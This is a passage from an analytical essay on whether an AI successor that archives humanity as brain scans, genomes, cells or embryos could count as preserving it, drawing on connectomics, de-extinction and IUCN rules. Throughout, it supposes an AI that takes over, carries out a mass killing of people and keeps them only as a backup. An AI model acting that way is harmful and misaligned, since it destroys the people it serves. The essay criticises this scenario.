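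Languages are more like humanity as a whole, because they exist only among groups of people. Wampanoag, a Native American language from what is now Massachusetts, had no fluent speakers for more than a century. In the 1990s Jessie Little Doe Baird and others began to revive it from old documents, including a seventeenth-century Bible, and her daughter grew up speaking it. The documents left gaps, some of which the revivers had to fill using related languages.

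*Ethnologue*, a catalogue of the world's languages, calls a language dormant if nobody speaks it well but a community still identifies with it. If no such community remains, the language is extinct, however good its dictionaries are. Wampanoag was dormant because Wampanoag people still thought of it as theirs. An archived humanity would have no living community to claim it. A successor might see itself as humanity's heir, but one that kept the archive only because it might be useful would be more like a library that owns a dictionary of a language than a community that identifies with the language.

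### Being able to revive people and intending to

Bensinger's phrase "information-theoretically revivable" requires only that the information exists somewhere, which is far too weak a condition for humanity's survival. Many physicists think that information is never completely destroyed, only scattered beyond anyone's reach. If they are right, the dodo also meets this condition, even though it is extinct.

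A stricter condition is that someone can carry out the revival, with the records and machinery available. For a single life, this may be enough. If a surgeon cools a patient and then decides to go home, the patient doesn't die at that moment, because a colleague could still warm them up. The surgeon's intention affects what will happen to the patient, but not their present condition.

Intentions matter more for institutions than for people. A parliament in recess still exists because its members plan to come back. If they all go home for good, it has ended, even though the building is still there and they could return. Humanity is partly a population and partly a collection of shared practices. If a successor could revive everyone but never meant to, it might be fair to say that the people were suspended but their friendships, parliaments and choirs had ended.

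A successor that kept people as a backup would intend to revive them only if it needed them. It would be like a surgeon who planned to wake a patient only if the hospital ran short of staff. The patient might still be alive, but most people would say the hospital was storing them rather than treating them.

### The reply that a pause is not an end

If "extinct" means gone for good, no extinct species can return. *Philosophy and Ethics of Deextinction* sets out this argument and distinguishes *resurrection*, which brings back the species that disappeared, from *recreation*, which produces very similar organisms that may not belong to it. But a definition of "extinct" can't settle which of these a successor would be doing. If it would be resurrection, someone who insists on the definition should say that the stored species was never extinct.

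Campbell (2022), in *Why Katz is Wrong*, argues that de-extinction could truly resurrect a species. Another philosopher, Eric Katz, had claimed that animals made in a laboratory would lack the evolutionary history that defines the original species. Campbell replies that organisms get their history by inheriting genes from forebears who already had it. On this view, de-extinction is delayed reproduction, with human help, from forebears who died long ago. By the same reasoning, people whom a successor grew from stored human genomes would have human ancestors and a human history, and it would be wrong to treat them as imitations.

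This seems right about people who are eventually revived, but it doesn't apply to those who never are. When fog stops a football match, the stoppage is a pause if the players come back and the end of the match if they don't.

A successor that stored people to save resources probably wouldn't revive them, since storage saves the most when revival is unlikely. At a 1% chance of revival, storage would be permanent 99 times out of 100.

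Revival might also be partial. A successor that needed human judgement for some problem might wake 50 engineers and delete the rest of the archive. Humanity might then resume in a limited sense, but nearly everyone in storage would be permanently lost.

The claim that an archived humanity is only paused would be easier to believe if some people stayed awake. Suppose that most of humanity went into storage while a few thousand people lived on in a habitat, with the equipment and a schedule for reviving the others. The lineage would be unbroken, people would still be singing, and those in storage would have relatives waiting for them. Humanity would clearly have survived, but only because the successor had kept some living humans.

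## What brain scans and emulations can capture

Reviving anyone from storage would require a record detailed enough to work from, and nobody has made one of a whole human brain. As of late 2026, the fruit fly was the most complex animal whose entire central nervous system researchers had mapped. The best-known map of human brain tissue at the same level of detail covers about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of a brain.

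### From a brain to a wiring map

To make a connectome, technicians stain the fixed brain with heavy metals before slicing it, so that cell membranes stand out under the electron microscope. The images must be fine enough to show synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, gives the gap at a typical synapse as 20 to 40 nanometres and calculates that images need a resolution of 10 nanometres or better to show it.

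Where a fibre is thin or faint, the tracing software may split one neuron in two or join two into one, and a single false join can give a neuron hundreds of connections it doesn't have. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that correcting such errors in FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, took 33 person-years. At the same rate, correcting a map of one human brain would take about 20 million person-years.

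A successor would presumably have AIs do the proofreading, and software has already made the work much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the original roundworm map to about $100 for recent maps of zebrafish larvae. At $100 a neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Nowinski cites an estimate that imaging one human brain with the method used for the fly brain would take 17 million years, although X-ray imaging might eventually cut this to a few years or less. If each brain occupied one machine for three years, a successor would need 8 billion machines to scan everyone in that time.

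Another method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show its synapses. It also lets researchers label particular molecules and give each neuron a molecular barcode, which helps software match up the neuron's fragments.

### Flies, mice and a speck of human cortex

The FlyWire map has 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses, but it covers only the brain. Two maps published in 2026 add the nerve cord, which is roughly equivalent to a spinal cord. The main finding of one, published in *Nature* in June, is that many local circuits share control of the fly's behaviour, with no single command centre in the brain (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*). If people are at all similar, a scan of someone's brain would leave out part of what controls their body.

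The other map came out in September. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as the first finished connectome of an entire male fly's central nervous system, and WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that it contains 166,700 neurons.

Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The MICrONS project mapped a block of a mouse's visual cortex and published its main results in 2025. *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit* gives the block's dimensions as 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres. The block holds about 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Before killing the mouse, the team showed it videos and recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the block, so they could compare each neuron's activity with its connections. They found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected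 than their positions alone would predict. A separate model, trained on the recordings and not the wiring, could predict how the neurons would respond to new videos.

Surgeons removed the human sample, called H01, from the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old with epilepsy. It contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Most connections between pairs of neurons consist of a single synapse, but in rare cases one neuron makes more than 50 synapses onto another. Nobody knows what these unusually strong connections are for. A map of a brain also doesn't show what the person knew, since no one can point to anything in H01 and say what it meant to the patient.

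### What a wiring map leaves out

Mineault describes a connectome as a large table in which each entry gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another. Running the brain as a program would also require the strength of each synapse and the time a signal takes to cross it, which the table doesn't include.

The brain also responds to chemicals that spread through whole regions, including hormones from the rest of the body. A hungry fly reacts more strongly to sugar than one that has just eaten, although their brains are wired almost identically. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models still leave these chemicals out.

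A working brain also changes its own connections, and a map made at one moment doesn't contain the rules for those changes. Without those rules, an emulation of Ana might remember her wedding, but it would forget a stranger's name as soon as the activity in its simulated neurons shifted.

Even a complete map of an animal's neural wiring may not be enough to model all of its behaviour. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. Forty years later, models built on that map can reproduce specific behaviours but not everything the worm does.

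Recordings of brain activity can fill in some of the missing numbers. However, no method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. They add that passive recordings often fit many versions of a model equally well. To find the right version, researchers may have to switch particular neurons on or off and observe the effects, which they can do only while the brain is alive.

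Nobody knows how much of this detail a faithful emulation needs. A few standard types of neuron may be enough, or the emulation may have to track individual proteins. Computing power seems less of an obstacle, since large clusters have already run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain. To emulate a particular person, a network that size would also need that person's connection strengths.

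### What models of the fly got right

Given how much the map leaves out, the fly models have worked surprisingly well. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly's brain in which every neuron had the same electrical properties. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that makes a fly extend its mouthparts, as real flies do when they taste sugar. The model also correctly predicted several neurons that real flies need to start feeding.

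For another 2024 model, of the fly's visual system, researchers kept the real wiring and trained the unknown parameters until the network could detect motion. The Transmitter reported that the model then predicted which neurons in living flies respond to different visual stimuli. But most of the published models have made predictions about simple functions that neuroscientists already understood from recordings. This is a sensible place to start because the predictions can be checked, but it doesn't test whether a model can reveal something nobody knew.

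In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a simulated body, which walked and groomed its antennae. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) more modestly calls the fly a work in progress. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an investment blog article, reports that the fly's behaviour was 91% accurate, while the announcement, which Human Progress reposted, gives 95% for an earlier model without a body. Neither percentage is much evidence about memory, because the simulated fly had no learning rules and couldn't form memories.

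Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another group showed that a network based on a roundworm's connectome could also control a fly's body. They called it a "digital sphinx". A worm has no legs, so its wiring is very unlikely to contain instructions for walking on six, and the training must have supplied most of the skill. As The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains, this is a general hazard of using deep learning to model biology. Eon's fly may not have worked the same way, but the result makes a video of convincing walking fairly weak evidence that the underlying brain model is right.

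After the male fly map came out in September, people posted videos of virtual flies playing *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault looked for the source code and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had overtrained on one song and made little use of what it saw.

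More careful work followed in the autumn. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports behaviour from untrained wiring, which avoids the sphinx problem. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes survive when engineered parts move the body, but coordination needs stand-ins. This is roughly what one would expect if the wiring is enough for simple reactions, while movements such as walking depend more on details that a map leaves out.

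Flies are also an easy case for reasons other than size. Mineault points out that their brains are very alike and that wiring determines much of their behavior, whereas in the mammalian cortex a lot depends on learning. A fly model can therefore succeed by capturing what all flies have in common. To preserve Ana, a successor would have to capture what makes her different from other people, and none of these models has recovered anything a particular fly had learned.

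### What neuroscientists and doctors expect

Nobody has decoded a memory from a preserved brain, so the best available evidence on whether it is possible is expert opinion. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference.

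The survey asked about aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, a method that fixes the brain with chemicals and then stores it at a very low temperature. Respondents had to assume that the procedure had gone perfectly. They then estimated three probabilities:

| What would be possible in theory | Median estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Decoding at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain | 41% |
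| Making an emulation with the original's long-term memory behaviour, using recordings from other members of the species | 40% |
| Making such an emulation, using recordings from the same animal while it was alive | 62% |

Answers to the question about decoding memories had two peaks, at about 10% and 75%, so the median of 41% doesn't describe either group very well. Memory specialists gave a lower median than other respondents, 30% against 50%, but there were so few specialists that the difference could easily be chance.

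About 70% of survey respondents thought that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. But only 46% agreed that it would be possible in principle to read even one specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a complete snapshot of a brain's structure, and 32% disagreed. Asked what else might be needed, respondents most often answered measurements of the brain's changing activity.

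The median respondent expected someone to have emulated a roundworm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. Those dates are for human civilization as it looked in 2024. A successor might reach these milestones much sooner, though it would still need the information to be in the brain.

Doctors were more doubtful. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 334 US physicians about a similar case. The imaginary patient had been preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, and tests showed that the brain was intact down to its synapses and the distribution of important molecules. The physicians gave a median estimate of 25.5% for the chance that the brain still held a significant amount of the information behind the patient's memory and personality, "such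 that it may be technologically possible to revive this patient".

This figure is the chance that enough information remains in a patient whose preservation went extremely well, not the chance that a preserved patient will wake up. When asked whether preservation could plausibly lead to some form of revival, 28% of the doctors called it somewhat or very plausible and 47% somewhat or very implausible. Gizmodo reported that neurosurgeons were much more optimistic than the other doctors, but the survey included at most 40 neurosurgeons, and Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues describe the estimates as roughly consistent across specialties.

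Both surveys' results may be too optimistic. Only 7% of the conference neuroscientists and 12% of the memory specialists responded, and people interested in brain preservation were probably more likely to respond. One of the three researchers, Emil Kendziorra, works for the European Biostasis Foundation, a preservation organisation. But even if the true figure among neuroscientists were half as high, a successor could still expect a roughly one-in-five chance that well-preserved brains kept some memories.

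There is also a little direct evidence. *Structural brain preservation* points out that patients keep their long-term memories after operations in which the brain's electrical activity stops, so those memories can't depend on continuous activity. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes an experiment in which roundworms still showed learned behaviour after researchers froze and revived them. One of the paper's authors ran that experiment, and no other laboratory has replicated it. The experiment also revived the worms rather than reading a memory out of dead tissue.

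### How much data everyone's brain would take

The forum user who proposed cold storage allowed a few yottabytes for all of humanity, and Turchin's estimate assumed only exabytes. The human sample makes it possible to check these figures. H01's images of one cubic millimetre take up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes, as Karna reported in *Full scan of 1 cubic millimeter of brain tissue took 1.4 petabytes*. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the images of one brain would take up

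1.4 × 10¹⁵ × 1.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ bytes

or 1.7 zettabytes. For 8 billion people, the total is about 1.3 × 10³¹ bytes, which is 13 million yottabytes. That is millions of times more than the forum user allowed.

A successor could save space by keeping a list of synapses and discarding the images. Nowinski calculates that a brain with 86 billion neurons and 1,000 synapses per neuron has 43 trillion synapses, because each synapse belongs to two neurons. Nowinski's shortest version of the list uses 9 bytes per synapse, just enough to identify the two neurons it connects. A fuller version uses 46 bytes to include the position and size of each side of the synapse as well. Some estimates put the number of synapses per neuron at 10,000 rather than 1,000.

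| What the archive holds | One person | 8 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw images at H01's resolution | 1.7 zettabytes | 13 million yottabytes |
| Fuller list, 10,000 synapses per neuron | 19.8 petabytes | 158 yottabytes |
| Shortest list, 1,000 synapses per neuron | 0.39 petabytes | 3.1 yottabytes |

A few yottabytes would be enough to archive everyone only with the lowest synapse count and the barest list of synapses, which omits their strength. If recording each synapse's strength and receptors took another 100 bytes, the archive would grow to about 500 yottabytes.

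Exabytes of storage are far too little to record the brains of everyone alive. One exabyte divided among 8 billion people gives each person 125 megabytes, which might hold a compressed genome and some letters. Even the shortest list of one person's synapses is 3 million times bigger.

A successor would still need few resources to store the scans. At the density Turchin assumed, a yottabyte weighs very roughly a kilogram, so the raw images of everyone's brain would weigh about 13,000 tons. His habitat for living humans would weigh 100 billion tons. The archive objection would therefore hold even if the archive were several million times larger than estimated. Making the scans would take much more work than storing them.

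The archive's size gives a successor a reason to compress it, but a list of synapses would leave out details visible in the raw images, such as the shape of nearby supporting cells.

### What a successor could recover

A successor with better technology could overcome many of today's limits by scanning faster, tracing neurons more accurately and storing more data. It might also find information in existing images that people can't see. For example, electron microscope images don't directly show which chemical a neuron uses to send signals, but software can now predict it from subtle features of the images, and the fly models rely on those predictions. The size of a synapse also gives some idea of its strength.

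Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues expect aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation to keep proteins, fats and genetic material in place, so a later machine might be able to read them. Slicing and scanning the brain now would remove that possibility unless someone kept the slices in good condition.

Other losses would be permanent. Preservation stops the brain's activity and lets its electrical and chemical gradients run down, which *Structural brain preservation* suggests would probably erase short-term memories. Losing someone's last few minutes wouldn't matter much for most purposes, but decay is more serious. The surveys' scenarios involved perfect preservation or a patient whom doctors reached within minutes, but after a mass killing most brains would lie warm for hours or days. Structures that had broken down by then would be missing from even the best later scan.

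It can be hard to tell whether information in a brain has been lost. When neurons from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, get cold, the tiny spines that carry many of their synapses can disappear. The spines come back in the same places when the cells warm up, so something else in the tissue must mark where they belong. A scan of the cold brain would miss the spines, but if it recorded those marks, a successor that understood them could put the spines back. A scan that recorded only the visible connections would not include the marks.

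Recordings from living people are the hardest thing to replace. In the neuroscientists' survey, having recordings from the individual raised the median estimate of the chance of a successful emulation from 40% to 62%. A successor could make those recordings only before the person died. Even the 40% estimate assumed a large set of recordings from other members of the species and detailed measurements of every type of brain cell. A successor that killed everyone before collecting these would have worse odds, though it might grow new human brain tissue and study that.

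Knowledge of other people can help repair only what people have in common. *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit* reports that the blood vessels in H01 have collapsed and some of the cells around them have swollen. Anyone who knows what healthy vessels look like can recognise this damage and allow for it. But if similar damage had destroyed the synapses that held Ana's memory of her grandmother's kitchen, even a perfect understanding of human brains wouldn't reveal where those synapses had been. The successor could give her emulation a plausible memory of a kitchen, but neither the successor nor the emulation could tell that it was wrong.

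## Whether a population could be rebuilt from stored cells and genomes

A successor that wanted a human population again, but not anyone's memories, could start from genomes or frozen cells instead of brain scans. Conservation biologists have tried this with a few animals, and their results are the closest thing to a real test.

### What a genome file leaves out

A genome file is easy to keep, because a computer can copy it exactly and check the copies against each other. But DNA does nothing by itself, so a successor would have to build it from the file and put it into a living egg, which contains the machinery for reading it. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute built a whole bacterial genome from a computer file and got it to run a cell, but only by transplanting it into a living bacterium. That genome had about 1.1 million letters, and a human genome is nearly 3,000 times as long.

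The egg also supplies mitochondria, the structures that provide most of a cell's energy. They have a little DNA of their own but form only from existing mitochondria, so a stored record of that DNA isn't enough to make them. A successor with no human cells might have to use a chimpanzee egg. In laboratory dishes, human cells can function with chimpanzee mitochondria, though less efficiently than with their own.

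An embryo then needs a womb, and a newborn gets many of its first gut microbes from its mother. According to 2016 guidance on extinct species from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), differences like these, or having no other members of its species to learn from, could make even a clone unlike the original animal.

A frozen skin cell is a better starting point than a genome file because it has mitochondria and the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. To clone an animal from one, technicians remove the nucleus from an egg and replace it with the stored cell's nucleus. The egg might eventually be made from frozen cells too. *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation* (Turner, Keyte and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that turns body cells into stem cells and then into eggs or sperm. The method has worked in laboratory animals,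 but for the northern white rhinoceros, researchers have so far made only cells resembling the precursors of eggs and sperm.

Birds are harder to clone. The nucleus of a chicken's egg cell is about one ten-thousandth as wide as the cell and very hard to find in the yolk. Breeders instead move the cells that will become sperm or eggs into an embryo of another species. In one experiment, a guinea fowl produced chicken sperm that fathered normal chicken embryos.

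### Animals cloned from the freezer

The bucardo, or Pyrenean ibex, was the first extinct animal to be brought back. The last of these wild goats, a female, died in 2000. *Production of Cloned Bighorn Sheep Embryos Using ISCNT via HMC* describes how researchers fused her skin cells with eggs from domestic goats and placed the embryos in Spanish ibex or ibex-goat hybrids. *De-Extinction* reports that one kid was born alive in 2003 and died seven minutes later of a lung deformity. Turner and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the kid and its surrogate mother may have caused the defect. Even a healthy kid wouldn't have restored the population, because all the cells came from one female and all her clones would be female.

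Cloning has gone better for the black-footed ferret, a North American species that still exists. Apart from the clones and their offspring, every living black-footed ferret descends from the same seven animals. In 1988 scientists froze cells from Willa, a ferret with no living descendants. Her cells contain about three times as much genetic diversity as the living population, Smithsonian Magazine reported. The first clone, Elizabeth Ann, was born in 2020 but couldn't breed because of a problem with her reproductive organs, which US officials say cloning didn't cause. Two more, Noreen and Antonia, were born in May 2023 (ABC News' *Cloning makes three* covers all three clones). In 2024 Antonia mated with an ordinary male and had three kits, two of which survived (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024).

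The roughly 3,000 Przewalski's horses alive today descend from 12 animals captured between 1898 and 1947. *Endangered Przewalski’s Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* reports the births of two clones of a stallion whose cells had been frozen since 1980. Domestic horses provided the eggs and served as surrogate mothers.

Cells can still produce healthy animals after decades in liquid nitrogen, but nobody has yet restarted a population from frozen cells alone. The ferret and horse projects added lost genes to existing populations, and the clones had others of their own kind to breed with.

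### The dire wolves

Colossal Biosciences, the Texas company where Turner and colleagues work, has attempted something closer to starting from a stored genome sequence. Dire wolves died out more than 10,000 years ago and left no living cells. Colossal read DNA from two fossils, a tooth about 13,000 years old and a skull about 72,000 years old, and used the reconstructed genome to guide its editing of grey wolf cells. It made 20 edits in 14 genes, then cloned the edited cells using dog eggs and surrogate mothers.

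The first two pups were born in October 2024, and Colossal announced them and a third in April 2025. *Engineered proxies and the illusion of de-extinction* reports 2 live births from 45 embryos. At that rate, a successor would need about 22,500 embryos, and somewhere to gestate them, to produce 1,000 cloned babies.

Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, has described the company's gene-edited wolves as "grey wolves with 20 edits", in an interview that Boing Boing (2025) quoted. She estimates that dire wolves and grey wolves share 99.5% of their DNA, as Scientific American reported. A wolf's genome has about 2.4 billion letters, so the remaining 0.5% is about 12 million. Many of those differences probably have no effect, but 20 edits can't cover much of what distinguished dire wolves from grey wolves.

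The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group wrote in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) that the pups are neither dire wolves nor acceptable substitutes for them. It saw no evidence that the pups looked like dire wolves rather than grey wolves. It added that scientists know little about how dire wolves behaved, and that the mammoths and giant ground sloths that dire wolves hunted are extinct. Colossal maintains in *IUCN SSC Alignment* that the project follows the IUCN's guidance and that its main purpose is to develop tools for conservation.

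Two more pups arrived on September 18 and October 30, 2026, bringing the total to five. Lapointe (2026), in *Colossal Biosciences Unveils 2 New Dire Wolf Pups*, reports that they are clones of each other but come from a new donor, so they aren't related to the first three. Colossal plans to build a genetically diverse population by editing cells from many unrelated donors. The donors are all grey wolves, so the pack would have the diversity of grey wolves, not that of the original dire wolves.

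Colossal had aimed for a mammoth pregnancy in 2027, but *The Woolly Mammoth's Comeback Is Taking Longer Than Expected* (Kluger, 2026) reported in August that the company now expects a mammoth sometime in the 2030s.

A successor would have much better material than Colossal did. It could store complete genomes from billions of people, along with their cells, so it wouldn't have to guess at missing pieces or settle for 20 edits. The dire wolves mainly show what happens when genome data survives but living cells don't. Restorers then have to take the rest from a relative, so the resulting animal is mostly that relative.

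### How the IUCN classes stored and restored species

The IUCN keeps the Red List, the main international catalogue of threatened species. Under its 2001 criteria, a species is Extinct when there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died. It is Extinct in the Wild when it survives only in cultivation, in captivity, or as an introduced population well outside its former range.

Before 2019, assessors using this scheme could class a plant that survived only as stored seeds as Extinct. *Extinct, or ‘just’ extinct in the wild?* (Dalrymple, 2019) explains how the IUCN changed the rule that year. Such a plant can now count as Extinct in the Wild, but only if the seeds are viable, the storage is adequate, and somebody has a working method for growing the seeds into fertile plants and returning the species to its habitat. The new wording covers plants and fungi, so an animal that survived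 only as frozen embryos would presumably still be Extinct.

The Red List leaves out humans, but its rules are easy to apply to them by analogy. Under the IUCN (2024) guidelines, animals don't count as wild if they would die out within ten years without intensive help, such as keepers providing most of their food. A few thousand people in a space habitat who relied on a successor for food and air would therefore be Extinct in the Wild. A million frozen embryos wouldn't qualify even under the seed rule, because there is no way to grow them without living mothers.

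The IUCN's separate guidance on restored animals, published in 2016, calls them *proxies*, meaning substitutes for an extinct species in some respect, such as appearance, behaviour or ecological role. It applies the term to clones as well as edited animals because it holds that no existing method produces a faithful copy. *De-Extinction* objects that the cloned bucardo was a faithful copy. It argues that if small differences in upbringing and gene activity made the clone a proxy, every species that zoos have bred and released would also be a proxy of itself. This seems right about the clone's biology, although philosophers still dispute whether a restored species is the same species.

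The IUCN also warns that frozen collections could make people complacent about extinction, and advises against pausing protection of a species, even temporarily, in the hope of reviving it later. This is roughly the archive objection from the perspective of the stored species. The collections are growing anyway. Phelan (2026), in *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup*, reported in June that the US Fish and Wildlife Service and Colossal would build a DNA store for endangered species.

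### Lost songs and migration routes

Animals also need learned behavior that their cells don't contain. The regent honeyeater, an Australian songbird, has only a few hundred members left in the wild. Young males learn their song from older males rather than inheriting it, and some can't find a teacher now that the birds are scarce. In 2021 the ecologist Ross Crates and colleagues reported that about 12% of males sang only the songs of other species, and that males with unusual songs were less likely to find a mate.

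An archive would contain recordings of the honeyeaters' song, but playing them may not be enough to teach it. Keepers have tried teaching captive-bred honeyeaters with both recordings and wild-born males, and the live tutors seem to have worked better.

Whooping cranes learn their migration routes from older cranes. Hunting and wetland loss had reduced the species to fewer than 25 birds by 1941. When conservationists started an eastern flock in 2001, the young birds had no experienced adults to follow, so pilots in crane costumes flew ultralight aircraft to lead them about 1,200 miles from Wisconsin to Florida. The cranes needed to be led only once, and flew back on their own in spring. The ecologist Thomas Mueller and colleagues later found that groups with an experienced bird kept to a straighter path. A group with a seven-year-old strayed about 38% less than a group of one-year-olds.

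The cranes migrated well but raised few chicks. By 2015 conservationists had released nearly 250 of them, and only about ten of their chicks had survived long enough to fly. The Fish and Wildlife Service ended the aircraft flights, partly because it suspected that birds reared by people in costumes had not learned how to be parents. Biting flies had also driven many cranes off their nests, so the cranes' upbringing was probably only part of the problem.

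A successor could teach humans without being human, as the pilots taught cranes, provided it knew what humans needed to learn. The pilots knew that cranes needed a route, but nobody had a list of what a chick learns from watching its parents. A successor with no living humans to observe might not discover a similar gap in its knowledge until the first generation grew up.

### Frozen embryos

Frozen embryos avoid several problems with cloning. Each has human mitochondria and a new mixture of two people's genes, and doesn't need an egg donor. US clinics alone probably hold more than a million, a far broader genetic base than the ferrets' seven founders.

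The longest-stored embryo known to have resulted in a birth was created in 1994, and Thaddeus Pierce was born from it in Ohio on July 26, 2025. Newsday (2025) gives the time in storage as 11,148 days, or about 30 and a half years, whereas Guinness World Records' *The 30-year-old infant* gives at least 31 years and 56 days. Two of the three embryos from the same donor were still viable after thawing, and one implanted. In September 2026, ABC News reported a birth to a 54-year-old Greek woman whose embryo had been frozen for 22 years.

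Embryos could probably last much longer than that. At the temperature of liquid nitrogen, almost all chemistry stops, and the main threat is background radiation, which damages DNA that a frozen cell can't repair. In experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, frozen mouse embryos exposed to roughly 2,000 years' worth of background radiation showed little harm. A successor that wanted to wait a million years would need heavy shielding, or it could store the genomes as files and do the extra work of rebuilding cells later.

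### Artificial wombs

Today's artificial wombs are intended for babies born far too early, at 22 to 25 weeks of pregnancy. They supply oxygen and food through the umbilical cord, so the baby doesn't have to breathe air before its lungs are ready. *Considering the Developing Entity in an Artificial Womb as a Patient* calls this *partial ectogenesis*, as opposed to *total ectogenesis*, in which all development takes place outside the body.

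So far researchers have tested artificial placentas on animals. A Barcelona team can keep animal fetuses alive for 21 days and has recorded survival for 13 months after birth with good brain development, according to Europa Press' *Desarrollan una placenta artificial donde los fetos prematuros pueden sobrevivir 21 días* (2026). In September the team told Spanish radio station Onda Cero that it hoped to run a first human test in two or three years. Matt Kemp, who leads a project in Perth that uses sheep, estimates in Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026) that the devices are at least 10 to 15 years from clinical use.

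Those devices would cover only the end of a pregnancy. For the start, researchers have grown human embryos in dishes for about 13 days, stopping before the widely accepted limit of 14. Doctors count weeks of pregnancy from the mother's last period, so a fetus at 22 weeks is about 20 weeks past fertilization. No device covers the roughly 18 weeks in between, out of about 38 from fertilization to birth. Most of the organs and the placenta form during that gap.

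Turner and colleagues cite an experiment that kept mouse embryos growing outside the womb from day 5 to day 11, about half their gestation, but they add that nobody has yet grown any mammal to full term this way. A successor could probably solve this, but it would need embryos to practise on, and the early attempts would probably produce dead or damaged babies. It wouldn't need an artificial womb if it had kept some living women who were willing to carry the embryos.

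### The first generation

Suppose a successor learns to gestate frozen embryos outside a human womb, and machines raise the 1,000 babies that result. The children would inherit human bodies and the ability to learn a language. They wouldn't get their mothers' antibodies or microbes, though vaccines and stored microbe samples might make up for much of that.

Children grown from stored cells would need responsive interaction as well as food and recordings. In a 2003 experiment, the psychologist Patricia Kuhl and colleagues exposed nine-month-old American babies to Mandarin. Those who played with a live speaker learned to tell two Mandarin sounds apart, but those who got the same material on video or audio did not. A machine that talked with a baby and responded to it might work as well as a person, but nobody has raised a child that way. Studies of Romanian orphanages, where staff fed children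 but gave them little attention, found lasting harm in many of the children. Those who moved to foster families did better than those who stayed.

Children can also create some things that nobody teaches them. In the late 1970s Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children, most of whom had no shared language. Within a few years they had begun to invent one, and younger pupils made its grammar richer. So if the machines taught language badly, 1,000 children growing up together would probably still develop a language, but they wouldn't recreate existing languages such as Portuguese or inventions such as the violin.

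A rebuilt population would get most of its culture from records chosen by the successor. The successor could leave out religions, revolutions, or what had happened to earlier humans, and no human adult would be around to contradict it. Knowledge that nobody had recorded well would be missing whatever the successor chose, which might include how a midwife can feel that a baby is lying the wrong way.

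The second generation would have human parents, but those parents would never have seen a human adult look after a baby. Humans may cope with this better than the cranes did, since people who grow up in institutions often become good parents. However, those people can usually watch other families and ask them for help. The "fake society" in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, in which AIs play human adults, is meant to provide such examples, but it would work only as well as the AIs understood human adults.

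### What each archive would need

Some archives could restart a human population with fairly modest help, and others would need a successor to rebuild most of the biology.

| Archive | What it provides | What the successor would have to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genome files | DNA sequences | synthetic DNA, living eggs, wombs, microbes, carers, a culture |
| Frozen body cells | living cells with complete DNA | eggs, or a way to make them from the cells; wombs, microbes, carers, a culture |
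| Frozen embryos | embryos ready to develop | wombs, microbes, carers, a culture |
| Cultural records | languages, skills and history, as far as people recorded them | people, and someone to teach them |
| Brain scans | perhaps the memories and skills of adults | working emulations, and separate cells or genomes for new bodies |

The best archive would combine embryos, records and emulations of people. Embryos could provide the bodies, records could provide the culture, and emulations of parents and teachers, if they worked, could raise the children. An emulation of a midwife might preserve knowledge that she had never managed to put into words. A successor that kept only embryos and books would have to raise and teach the children itself.

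The successor would also have to stay committed for a long time. A population of 1,000 that doubled every 25 years would take about 575 years to reach 8 billion. The machines could stop raising children after the first generation, but an early epidemic or a failed food supply could still kill everyone unless the successor kept watching.

Living animals have a much better record of rebuilding populations than frozen cells do. The European bison died out in the wild, and only 54 remained in captivity. Several thousand now roam Europe, all descended from those captives, according to Mongabay (2023). The captive bison could carry and raise calves themselves, so no one had to invent an artificial womb. If a successor seriously expected to want humans again, keeping a few thousand people alive would be a far safer choice than freezing cells, though it would have to feed them in the meantime.

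## Whether stored or simulated people could supply knowledge, backup and judgement

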